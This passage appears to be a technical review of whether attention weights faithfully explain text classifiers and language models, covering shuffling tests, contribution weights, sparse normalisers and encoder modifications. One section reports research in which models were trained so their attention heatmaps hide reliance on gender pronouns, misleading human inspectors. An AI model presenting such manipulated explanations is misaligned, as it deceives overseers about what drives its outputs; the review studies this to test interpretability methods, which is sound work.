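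Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, annotators usually said yes, both for film reviews and for bAbI, a set of simple question-answering tasks. After the weights were shuffled, the model still classified 84 per cent of the film reviews correctly, but it answered only 24 per cent of the bAbI questions correctly. So the attention weights on a film review may look sensible but have little effect on how the model classifies it.

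In transformers, shuffling the weights hurt performance on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. The gating argument does not apply to transformers, because each word's weights depend on the other words in the text.

### Models trained to show misleading weights

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily a developer could exploit the gap between weights and reliance. They made a list of "impermissible" words, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

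R = −λ log(1 − total attention on impermissible words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half of the attention is on those words and only 0.01 when 1 per cent is. The penalty depends only on the weights, so the model can keep using the words as long as their weights stay small.

In one task, Pruthi and colleagues labelled biographies by the person's gender, which they determined only from the pronouns. A recurrent classifier was 63.3 per cent accurate without the pronouns and 100 per cent accurate with them, and in the second case gender words received 96.8 per cent of its attention. After training with the penalty, these words received almost no attention, but accuracy was still 100 per cent, which the model could reach only by using the pronouns. In a more realistic task, telling surgeons from other physicians, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent while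 accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. People who saw the manipulated heatmaps tended to believe that the model did not use gender.

The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. When Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and made the whole review impermissible, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 per cent.

These results show that a small attention weight does not prove a model ignored a word. They do not measure how often ordinary training produces misleading weights, because these models were trained to deceive. They also raise a problem for any attention variant that reshapes the weights by adding a term to the training loss, because the heatmap can change while the model keeps using the same words.

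### How weights and evidence come apart

The first cause is the encoder. In "boring predictable film", it may already have mixed information from "boring" into the vector at "film". Serrano and Smith suspect that recurrent encoders learn to spread the signal from a few informative words over many positions. This would explain why their models kept the same prediction after losing most of their attention weights.

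Spreading the evidence also makes the weights interchangeable. Suppose that three positions would give output scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 if each had all the attention, because the encoder has copied the same evidence to each. Two opposite heatmaps then give almost the same result:

weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1): 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.00

weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8): 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 2.07

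The predicted probabilities are 0.88 and 0.89. If the evidence is still separate and the positions are worth 4, 0 and −1, the same weights give

weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1): 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.1

weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8): 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4

Now the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.40, which are opposite predictions. Shuffling the weights is a much harsher test in the second case than in the first, where it tests almost nothing.

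Even when the evidence is separate, different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. A binary classifier turns all its attention weights into one score. For a 179-token review, the weights have to meet two constraints: they must add up to one and produce that score. This leaves 177 independent ways to adjust them without changing the prediction.

A transformer head's weights are more constrained because the head outputs a whole vector. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that these weights are generally not unique either once the text is long enough. Each head in the base version of BERT uses 64-dimensional vectors, so once a text has more than 65 tokens, the weights can change in some directions while still adding up to one and giving the same output. A 128-token text has at least 63 such directions.

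The proof shows that alternatives exist, but some may differ only slightly from the original weights, and the model might never compute them. Brunner and colleagues therefore also calculated "effective attention" by subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention does not.

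Value vectors also differ in length and direction. A tiny weight on a very long vector can add as much to the score as a large weight on a short one, and two large vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Pruthi and colleagues found that when the impermissible words could not pass information to their neighbours, models tended to enlarge those words' vectors, compensating for the small weights.

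Transformers repeat the mixing in every layer. Brunner and colleagues found that a position's own word contributes less to its vector with each layer of BERT, although it usually remains the largest single contributor. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, responded by measuring how much each position affects every other within each layer, then combining the results across layers. Their measure covers the whole attention block, including the residual connection, which adds each position's earlier vector back to attention's output. They report that it gives more faithful explanations than gradient-based methods.

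Language models can also behave differently while their average attention looks nearly the same. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models were told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it succeeded. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

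### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct attention for the length and direction of the value vectors. Let oᵢ be the output of the attention layer at position i, αᵢⱼ the attention weight on position j, and vⱼ the value vector of position j after the layer's output projection. The contribution weight is

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

The middle factor is the length of the value vector divided by the length of the output vector. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights add up to one over all positions and heads, but individual weights can be negative.

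An attention head might give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two positions whose vectors lie along the same line, with values of −0.25 and 6. The output is then −0.2 + 1.2 = 1.0, and the contribution weights are −0.2 and 1.2. The position with 80 per cent of the attention slightly reduces the output, while the entire positive contribution comes from the other position.

Something similar happens in real language models, where the first token often gets a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average, but its contribution weight was only 0.14. Among the later tokens, attention alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in contribution weights, while attention multiplied by the cosine accounted for 83 per cent.

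Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set value vectors to zero, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens in each layer. Their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the resulting changes in perplexity, a measure that is higher when a model predicts text less well.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights beat raw attention in both directions, for every model and at every removal rate. Cunningham and Cirone plot the margin as curves and give no single number for it. Multiplying attention by vector length closed part of the gap, and also accounting for the vector's direction brought the largest improvement. Results on ordinary web text were similar, except for DeepSeek-7B when few top-ranked tokens were removed.

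The result depends on protecting sinks from removal, as the main test does. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. They treat this as a failure of raw attention, since sinks carry no meaning. Under the usual comprehensiveness measure, though, a collapse after removing the top-ranked tokens counts in a ranking's favour. In their own experiments, shrinking the first token's value vector steadily raised perplexity, which suggests that sinks matter to the model. Contribution weights therefore seem better than raw attention at finding the meaningful words a model uses, but not necessarily at finding everything it needs.

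Computing contribution weights doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the model still mixes information across positions. A contribution weight describes how much one position shaped the output of one layer, and in a late layer, much of the content of the vector at "film" may still come from "boring".

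## Attention functions that give some words exactly zero weight

Unlike contribution weights, which describe an existing model better without changing it, sparse normalisers change the model so that unimportant words get zero weight. Softmax gives every word some weight, such as the 12 per cent for "film" in "boring predictable film". In a long review, many of these small weights add up, and the heatmap has no clear boundary between words that count and words that don't.

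### Sparsemax

Attention weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The lists of numbers that meet both conditions form the probability simplex, which for three words is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, treat the attention scores as a point in space and take the nearest point on the simplex as the weights:

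sparsemax(s) = the p on the simplex that minimises Σᵢ (pᵢ − sᵢ)²

The scores usually lie outside the triangle, and the nearest point is often on an edge or at a corner, where at least one weight is zero.

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier τ to make the weights add up to one, gives pᵢ = sᵢ − τ for every word with a positive weight. A word that scores below τ would need a negative weight, so it gets zero instead:

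pᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − τ)

If k words have positive weights, those weights add up to one only when

τ = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k

To find k, the algorithm sorts the scores from highest to lowest and takes the largest k for which

1 + k × (k-th score) > sum of the k highest scores

This condition holds when the k-th word would still get a positive weight. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, it holds at k = 1 (2.0 > 1.0) and k = 2 (2.2 > 1.6) but fails at k = 3, where −0.5 is not greater than 1.1. So k is 2, the threshold τ is (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, and the weights are 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Their squared distance from the scores is 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the softmax weights.

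Sparsemax preserves the differences between the scores of words that get nonzero weight. "Boring" is 0.4 higher than "predictable" in both score and weight, and a word that scores at least 1 higher than all others gets all the weight. The scale of the scores therefore controls how many words get nonzero weight. Doubling the three scores gives weights of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and tripling them gives 1, 0 and 0. Since the model learns its scores, it also learns how sparse its attention should be on each text.

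Sparsemax works with ordinary gradient training. If k words have nonzero weight, raising one of their scores by a small amount ε raises that word's weight by ε(1 − 1/k) and lowers each of the others by ε/k. A small change to the score of a word with zero weight has no effect, so that score gets no training signal from that text.

### Entmax and learned sparsity

Softmax and sparsemax are closely related. As Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) explain in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, both choose the weights p that maximise

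Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ + H(p)

The first term is largest when all the weight is on the highest score, while H, an entropy, is largest when the weight is spread evenly. Softmax uses the Shannon entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, and sparsemax uses the Gini entropy, ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The slope of the Shannon entropy becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so giving a word a tiny weight always increases the sum of the two terms. The slope of the Gini entropy is only ½ at that point, so a word with a low enough score gets zero weight.

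Peters and colleagues connect the two with a family of entropies that has one parameter, α:

H_α(p) = Σᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ^α) / (α(α − 1))

The resulting normaliser, α-entmax, has the form

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 2 this is sparsemax, and as α approaches 1 it becomes softmax. Any α above 1 can produce zeros. For most values of α, a computer has to find τ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Peters and colleagues also give an exact algorithm, based on sorting, for α = 1.5. With α = 1.5, the three example words get weights of about 0.64, 0.36 and 0.002. "Film" would need a score of −0.6 or lower to get zero weight, compared with 0.3 or lower under sparsemax.

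Transformer heads do different jobs, so one value of α may not suit them all. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, let each head learn its own, using

α = 1 + σ(a)

where a is a trained parameter and σ keeps α between 1 and 2. This adds only 144 parameters to their translation model, one for each head. Most of the heads they tracked moved towards softmax early in training, and some then became much sparser. In the part of the model that reads the source sentence, the final values clustered near 2 and between 1 and 1.5. Some heads still gave every word some weight, which Correia and colleagues take as a hint that a fully sparse transformer may not be the best design.

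### Accuracy in classification and translation

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Sparsemax attention reached 82.20 per cent accuracy on the test set, compared with 82.08 for softmax attention and 80.99 for a model without attention. On the development set, softmax scored higher, at 82.86 to sparsemax's 82.52, so the two were effectively tied.

Peters and colleagues found that recurrent models with 1.5-entmax beat softmax models by 0.6 to 1.0 BLEU points when translating from English into German and Japanese and in both directions between Romanian and English. However, the entmax models used it in the output layer, which chooses the next word, as well as in attention. When Peters and colleagues varied the two functions separately on German-to-English translation, sparser attention had a very small positive effect, and the choice of output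 function mattered much more.

They also tested the two changes separately on their second task, producing inflected forms such as "drawn" from "draw". With an ordinary softmax output and about 10,000 training examples per language, accuracy fell from 93.15 per cent with softmax attention to 92.32 with 1.5-entmax and 90.98 with sparsemax. With about 1,000 examples per language, it rose from 82.55 with softmax attention to 83.20 with 1.5-entmax and 83.13 with sparsemax. This is consistent with a regularising effect that helps most when data are scarce, though the two settings also covered different numbers of languages.

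Correia and colleagues changed only the attention. These are the BLEU scores of their transformers:

| Normaliser | German to English | Japanese to English | Romanian to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.79 | 21.57 | 32.70 | 26.02 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 29.83 | 22.13 | 33.10 | 25.89 |
| Entmax, learned α | 29.90 | 21.74 | 32.89 | 26.93 |

The largest gain, 0.91 points, came from learned α on the largest dataset, which has 4.5 million sentence pairs. Fixed α lost 0.13 points there. The table gives one score per model, and scores for the recurrent models of Peters and colleagues varied by up to about 0.4 points between runs, so most of these differences could be noise. The results are stronger evidence that sparse attention does not hurt translation quality than that it improves it.

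### Long inputs and speed

Sparse attention has a clearer advantage on long texts. Suppose one relevant word scores 5 and every other word scores 0. Softmax gives the relevant word 70 per cent of the attention in a 64-word text but only 0.2 per cent in a 65,536-word text. 1.5-entmax gives it all the attention in both, because a lead of 2 over every other word is enough at any text length. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding a word always lowers the weights of the others under softmax but can leave them unchanged under entmax.

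Entmax can also exclude too much. In a longer text the highest and lowest scores tend to lie further apart, so fewer words survive, even when many are relevant. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

δ + β(log n)^γ

where n is the length of the text, and each head learns how to set β and γ. A negative γ makes the multiplier shrink as the text grows, which keeps more words in.

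Vasylenko and colleagues trained a model with this normaliser on sequences of 64 tokens and tested it on associative recall, a synthetic task in which the model retrieves items paired with given keys. It was still 95.3 per cent accurate at about 65,000 tokens. The task suits sparse attention because only a few tokens matter for each answer, and the model's method of encoding word positions also helped. The researchers also report better language modelling on long texts, including more accurate retrieval at eight times the training length, without worse results on short texts.

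Finding the threshold τ takes the most computation. The transformers that Correia and colleagues trained ran at 90 per cent of softmax's speed with fixed α and 75 per cent with learned α. *AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) speeds up the search by combining bisection with Halley's method, which uses the first and second derivatives to make better guesses. At α = 1.5 this takes 3 steps instead of 23. On random scores for sequences of 8,192 tokens, it took 2.38 milliseconds, compared with 36.67 for standard bisection.

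AdaSplash also skips all-zero blocks of the attention matrix. It always computes the output more slowly than FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of softmax attention, because the search for τ has to read the keys again. But over a full training step, which also computes gradients, AdaSplash is faster than FlashAttention-2 if the heads learn sparse enough weights.

### What a zero weight rules out

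The argument for interpretability is that a word with zero weight cannot have influenced the prediction. This is correct for a classifier without an encoder, because each vector represents only its own word. Deleting "film" leaves the other two weights at 0.70 and 0.30 and the prediction unchanged. Under softmax, deleting it would raise both weights.

With an encoder, a zero weight removes only the vector at that position. If "predictable" has a weight of 0.30 and a fifth of its vector came from "film", "film" would still supply 0.30 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, of the average that reaches the output layer. "Film" could also change the scores of the other words.

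A transformer's stacked layers add further routes by which a word can affect the output. If every position attends to five others in each of 12 layers, up to 5¹², or about 244 million, routes connect one final vector to the input. Every word in the text can therefore affect that vector even though most weights in every layer are zero.

Early papers on sparse attention offered little evidence on this question. Martins and Astudillo argued from plausibility, showing four sentence pairs in which sparsemax selected a few sensible words, such as "rides on" and "camel" for the hypothesis that a boy is riding an animal. Correia and colleagues found that sparse heads were easier to label. In each of their sparse models, two heads specialised in joining the pieces of split words and scored 83 to 90 per cent on their measure of this behaviour, while no softmax head scored above 80. They say that they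 studied the behaviour of heads rather than explanations for predictions.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested the claim directly in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They trained a recurrent classifier and a small two-layer transformer, each with softmax and with sparsemax, on film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and newsgroup posts. They first measured how widely the influence on each hidden state (the encoder's vector at one position) was spread across the input words. Their measure, a normalised entropy, is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence.

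Average entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. For the recurrent model on film reviews, it was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 179-word review, about 40 equally influential words would produce an entropy of 0.71. A heatmap that highlights three positions may therefore reflect information from dozens of words.

Meister and colleagues then compared the attention weights with gradients, taken once for the hidden states and once for the input words. The figures are average rank correlations (Kendall's τ):

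| Model and data | Hidden states, softmax / sparsemax | Input words, softmax / sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, film reviews | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| Recurrent, newsgroup posts | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| Recurrent, review sentences | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.44 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
| Transformer, review sentences | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.67 |

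Sparse weights almost always identified the important hidden states better. In the recurrent model this is partly automatic, because a hidden state with zero weight also has zero gradient. But the weights' agreement with the importance of the input words fell in four of the six cases, barely changed in one and rose clearly in one. With leave-one-out scores instead of gradients, sparsemax did slightly better in three cases and slightly worse in three.

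Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may make attention even less suitable as an explanation, possibly because the encoder spreads information over more hidden states in response. Their evidence that sparsity hurts interpretability is weaker than their evidence that it does not generally help. In one test, they varied the degree of sparsity and measured how evenly importance was spread over the input words. They write that importance became more spread out as attention became sparser, but the correlations in their table are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean the opposite. They also cite a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found that sparse attention made their explanations more useful.

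The expectation that sparsity helps persists in work on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, describes diffuse attention as hard to interpret and audit. But *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which uses learned gates to switch off attention edges, warns against treating the resulting sparse circuits as complete explanations.

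### When the relevant segment is known

Gradients are an imperfect standard for judging attention. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) avoided gradients by building tasks in which they knew which part of the input held the evidence. In their "selective dependence classification", each input consists of several segments, and only one, the foreground segment, determines the label. The training data do not identify this segment. A focus network scores each segment separately, a normaliser turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average.

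Pandey and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of inputs in which the foreground segment gets the highest score. The background segments carry no information about the label, so a model that is always right must get its information from the foreground segment. If its attention peaks elsewhere, the heatmap highlights the wrong evidence.

With softmax attention and simple two-dimensional data, they produced models that were 100 per cent accurate but focused correctly only 67 to 70 per cent of the time. This happened in three ways:

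- The focus network treated one of three foreground classes as background. The classifier could still recognise that class, because the average looked different when no segment from the other two classes stood out.
- The focus network was too simple to separate foreground from background, but the classifier learned to compensate for its mistakes.
- The classifier was powerful enough to read the label from a nearly equal average of all the segments, so training put little pressure on the focus network to improve.

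They then tested sparse normalisers on mosaics of nine small photographs. One photograph showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight came from different categories. The model averaged the photographs themselves in one version and features from the sixth layer of the focus network in the other. The table also includes spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, and hard attention, which passes on a single photograph. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

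| Attention | Photographs averaged: accuracy / correct focus | Features averaged: accuracy / correct focus |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 / 79.8 | 95.1 / 86.2 |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread-out weights | 94.8 / 80.0 | 95.4 / 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 / 91.4 | 94.2 / 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 / 91.1 | 95.1 / 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 / 87.6 | 74.5 / 86.5 |

When the model averaged photographs, sparsemax improved correct focus over softmax by almost 12 points and accuracy by less than 1. This is the best evidence here that a sparse normaliser can improve both. But sparsemax had no advantage when the model averaged features, or on a synthetic dataset of two-dimensional points, where it focused correctly 77.1 per cent of the time and softmax 77.8 per cent.

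Sparsity alone does not explain the gains. When the model averaged photographs, the penalty reduced the number of segments with more than 1 per cent of the attention from 4.2 to 3.5 but did not improve focus. When it averaged features, spherical softmax had the best focus even though it spread its weights over about 4.7 segments, as many as ordinary softmax.

These experiments used images and artificial points rather than text, and no information passed between the segments before the model averaged them. The wrong focus therefore cannot come from an encoder mixing information between positions, which was the problem Meister and colleagues studied in text classifiers. A sparse text model can have both problems, because it can select the wrong position and the vector at the right position can contain information from other words.

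## Making each attention weight reflect its own word

A sparse normaliser changes how scores become weights but does not change the encoder, so the vector at a selected position can still contain information about other words. Three groups of researchers addressed this problem. They trained the encoder to make its vectors less alike, trained it to keep each vector close to its own word, or multiplied each attention weight by a score that ignores context. Their experiments, from 2020 and 2021, mostly used recurrent encoders such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network).

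### Hidden states in a narrow cone

If all the hidden states of a text point in nearly the same direction, so does every weighted average of them, whatever the weights. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measure this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all T states:

conicity = (1/T) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄), where h̄ = (1/T) Σᵢ hᵢ

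The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) each lie at 45 degrees to their mean, so their conicity is 0.71. The states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) almost coincide with their mean, (1, 0), and have a conicity of 0.995. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 combine the first pair into (0.9, 0.1), and swapping the weights gives (0.1, 0.9). The same weights combine the second pair into (1, 0.08), and swapping them gives (1, −0.08), which most output layers would treat alike.

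Conicity also depends on the length of the text. If T states have equal magnitude and are all at right angles to one another, their conicity is 1/√T, which is 0.71 for two words but 0.07 for a 179-word review. As a baseline, Mohankumar and colleagues used vectors with random directions, whose conicity ranged from 0.02 to 0.30 across 12 datasets. Ordinary LSTMs trained on the same data had values from 0.43 to 0.77. The LSTMs' heatmaps also often looked odd; on Amazon reviews, for example, punctuation made up 10.5 per cent of the tokens but received 34 per cent of the attention.

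The researchers tried two ways to spread the states out. Their orthogonal LSTM computes a state ĥₜ as usual, then removes the part that points along m, the sum of the earlier states:

hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ · m) / (m · m)) m

If the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and the LSTM proposes (0.8, 0.6), the model keeps (0, 0.6). This rule is strict, because a word that means the same as an earlier one may need a similar state. The diversity LSTM is more flexible, keeping the ordinary LSTM and adding λ × conicity to the training loss, with λ set to 0.5 for most datasets. Conicity then fell by 71 to 93 per cent.

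The table shows percentage accuracy on 7 of the 14 tasks from the 12 datasets. The last column is for a model that reads each word without its context.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| Film reviews | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Diabetes notes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
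| Drug-reaction tweets | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 80.60 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

Each new model was less accurate than the ordinary LSTM on nine of the 14 tasks and more accurate on five, though Mohankumar and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. Most losses were small, and some may be noise because each model has only one score per task. On film reviews, the ordinary LSTM beat the model without context by 1.20 points, but the diversity LSTM lost 0.95 points of that lead. On single sentences, it lost the whole lead. Some of the extra transparency may therefore come from using less context.

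### Whether diverse states give better explanations

On several datasets, erasing hidden states in order of attention weight changed the prediction much sooner in both new models than in the ordinary LSTM. Shuffling the weights also changed the new models' output more. Both results follow partly from the training, since weights matter more when the states they multiply differ. Neither result shows that a weight reflects the word displayed with it.

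Two other tests concern which words receive attention. In one, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate extractor for each model to find a rationale, a short part of the text from which that model could still predict the label. On film reviews, the share of attention on the rationale rose from 47 per cent with the ordinary LSTM to 76 per cent with the diversity LSTM, although the rationale shrank from 22 to 17 per cent of the text. On Amazon reviews, the share rose from 35 to 40 per cent, but the rationale grew from 16 to 24 per cent of the text, so attention was less concentrated on it relative to its length. On six of the eight classification datasets, attention became more concentrated on the rationale by this measure.

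Attention weights also agreed better with gradients for the input words on 13 of the 14 tasks. On Amazon reviews, the average Pearson correlation, which compares the values rather than their ranks, rose from 0.43 to 0.77. The exception was SNLI, where the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

These results are better evidence than the shuffling test because neither favors a model simply because its predictions change easily. They still compare two models, each with its own rationales and gradients, so they give moderate support for the claim that the weights are more faithful in text classification. Bouwman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducibility study*, later repeated the work to examine whether enforced diversity improves transparency.

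The diversity LSTM's heatmaps were more plausible than the ordinary LSTM's. On Amazon reviews, punctuation's share of the attention fell from 34 to 13.8 per cent. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' heatmaps on four datasets, and the majority preferred the diversity LSTM's in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

### Keeping each state close to its word

Hidden states can have low conicity without each one representing its own word. Suppose an encoder copied every word's vector one position to the right. Its states would be about as diverse as the word vectors, and shuffling the attention weights could easily change the prediction. But in the phrase "predictable film", the weight displayed on "film" would apply to the vector for "predictable".

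Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, strengthen the link between word and state directly. They argue that training a classifier gives the encoder no reason to preserve words that don't help with the label, and that LSTMs already tend to forget their input. They tried four ways to keep the state hᵢ close to eᵢ, the context-free word vector that enters the encoder:

- Concatenation places eᵢ next to hᵢ, so attention averages both.
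- A residual connection adds eᵢ to hᵢ.
- Tying adds a penalty to the training loss, (δ/T) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖², where δ sets its strength.
- Masked-word training selects 15 per cent of the words, hides most of them, and has the encoder predict the originals from the states at their positions while it also learns to classify.

Tying and masked-word training add a word-level objective, which ordinary classifiers lack. With tying, a word vector of (1, 0) and a state of (0.6, 0.3) contribute 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to the sum, which penalises the encoder for adding context. Masked-word training is less direct, because the encoder needs neighbouring words to guess a hidden one. It encourages each state to describe its own word while still rewarding the use of context.

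The experiments used bidirectional LSTMs with additive and dot-product attention. The table gives the F1 score (%) with additive attention, averaged over five runs, followed by the points lost when the attention weights were shuffled.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masked-word training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 / 5.0 | 83.7 / 4.7 | 83.5 / 18.0 | 82.8 / 15.6 |
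| World or business news | 95.9 / 3.9 | 95.9 / 2.6 | 95.0 / 14.6 | 95.2 / 6.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 90.9 / 14.1 | 91.3 / 28.2 | 91.4 / 43.2 | 91.5 / 66.0 |
| Film reviews | 88.3 / 13.4 | 88.3 / 14.0 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 87.5 / 26.5 |
| Anaemia notes | 92.4 / 22.4 | 92.8 / 22.2 | 91.3 / 27.6 | 89.7 / 37.7 |

Concatenation barely changed the F1 score, but it made the model clearly more sensitive to shuffling only on newsgroup posts. Tying made every model more sensitive, with both kinds of attention, but it lowered the F1 score by 0.2 to 1.7 points in nine of ten comparisons. Masked-word training also lowered the score in nine of ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. With dot-product attention, masked-word training made the model slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the ordinary model on both film-review datasets.

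With the default starting values in PyTorch, a programming library, dot-product attention always ended up with equal weights. Tutek and Šnajder had to change those values to make the ordinary model a meaningful baseline.

To check whether the states retained their words, the researchers estimated the mutual information between states and word vectors, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. For frequent words in film-review sentences, it was 2.3 in the ordinary model, 3.7 with masked-word training, 4.9 with tying and 5.1 with a residual connection. Yet shuffling affected the residual model much as it did the concatenation model. Retaining the word in the state is apparently not enough if the state also contains evidence from the rest of the text, because the classifier can still use that evidence.

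Another measurement supports this reading. Tutek and Šnajder fed the output layer one state at a time to see what each position would predict alone. If each state described only its own word, a neutral word would give a probability near 0.5. In the ordinary news classifier with additive attention, the average position gave the correct class a probability of 0.89, so even the states of neutral words seem to have contained information about the class. The average was 0.82 with a residual connection, 0.70 with masked-word training and 0.62 with tying. A less confident model would also give lower probabilities, so we cannot attribute the drop entirely to states that better reflect their own words.

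The comparison between models is fairly safe evidence that tying makes predictions depend more on the attention weights, but the size of the drops in F1 needs more careful interpretation. F1 can fall to zero when a model puts every text in the negative class, as the tied dot-product model apparently did on anaemia notes once its weights were made equal. These notes average more than 1,900 words, so equal weights may have diluted the effect of a few decisive words.

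None of these tests removes words from the text to check whether the weights ranked them correctly. Tutek and Šnajder say their repairs are not foolproof and call for data with human-annotated rationales. They continued this work in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (2022).

A preliminary experiment suggests that attention weights may matter less in deeper encoders, which is a concern for transformers. Shuffling the ordinary model's weights lowered its score on film reviews by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, but by only 1.4 with three. With tying, the drop shrank from 43.3 to 21.3 points. Masked-word training did not follow this pattern, and the settings had been chosen for a single layer, so the results are tentative.

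### A score that ignores context

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder as it is and add a factor to the weighted sum:

c = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

The score sᵢ depends only on which word stands at position i, so "boring" has the same score in every review. The idea comes from bag-of-words models, which give each word in the vocabulary a single weight. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the method task-scaling, or TaSc, and compute the score in three ways:

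- Lin-TaSc learns one number uᵢ per word, multiplies the word vector eᵢ by it and adds up the entries of the result.
- Feat-TaSc learns a whole vector uᵢ per word and takes the dot product uᵢ · eᵢ, so different entries of eᵢ can count differently.
- Conv-TaSc starts like Lin-TaSc but passes the scaled vector through a small convolutional network before adding up. The network handles one word at a time, so no context enters.

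For the film reviews, which have a vocabulary of 12,147 words and use word vectors with 300 entries, Lin-TaSc adds 12,147 parameters and Feat-TaSc adds about 3.6 million. Feat-TaSc is less flexible than its parameter count suggests. The word vectors stay fixed during training, so both variants end up with one freely adjustable number per word, and any difference in results must come from how training reaches that number.

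In the running example, suppose "boring", "predictable" and "film" have scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1. Their contributions to the prediction change from −1.06, −0.35 and +0.06 to −1.59, −0.35 and +0.01, and the probability of a positive review falls from 0.21 to 0.13. The attention weights do not change, so their heatmap omits the scores, one more factor that affects the prediction.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested TaSc on five datasets, using additive and dot-product attention with five encoders. The encoders were two recurrent networks (an LSTM and the simpler GRU), a convolutional network, a feed-forward network and BERT. The datasets were film-review sentences, film reviews, drug-reaction tweets, news and anaemia notes.

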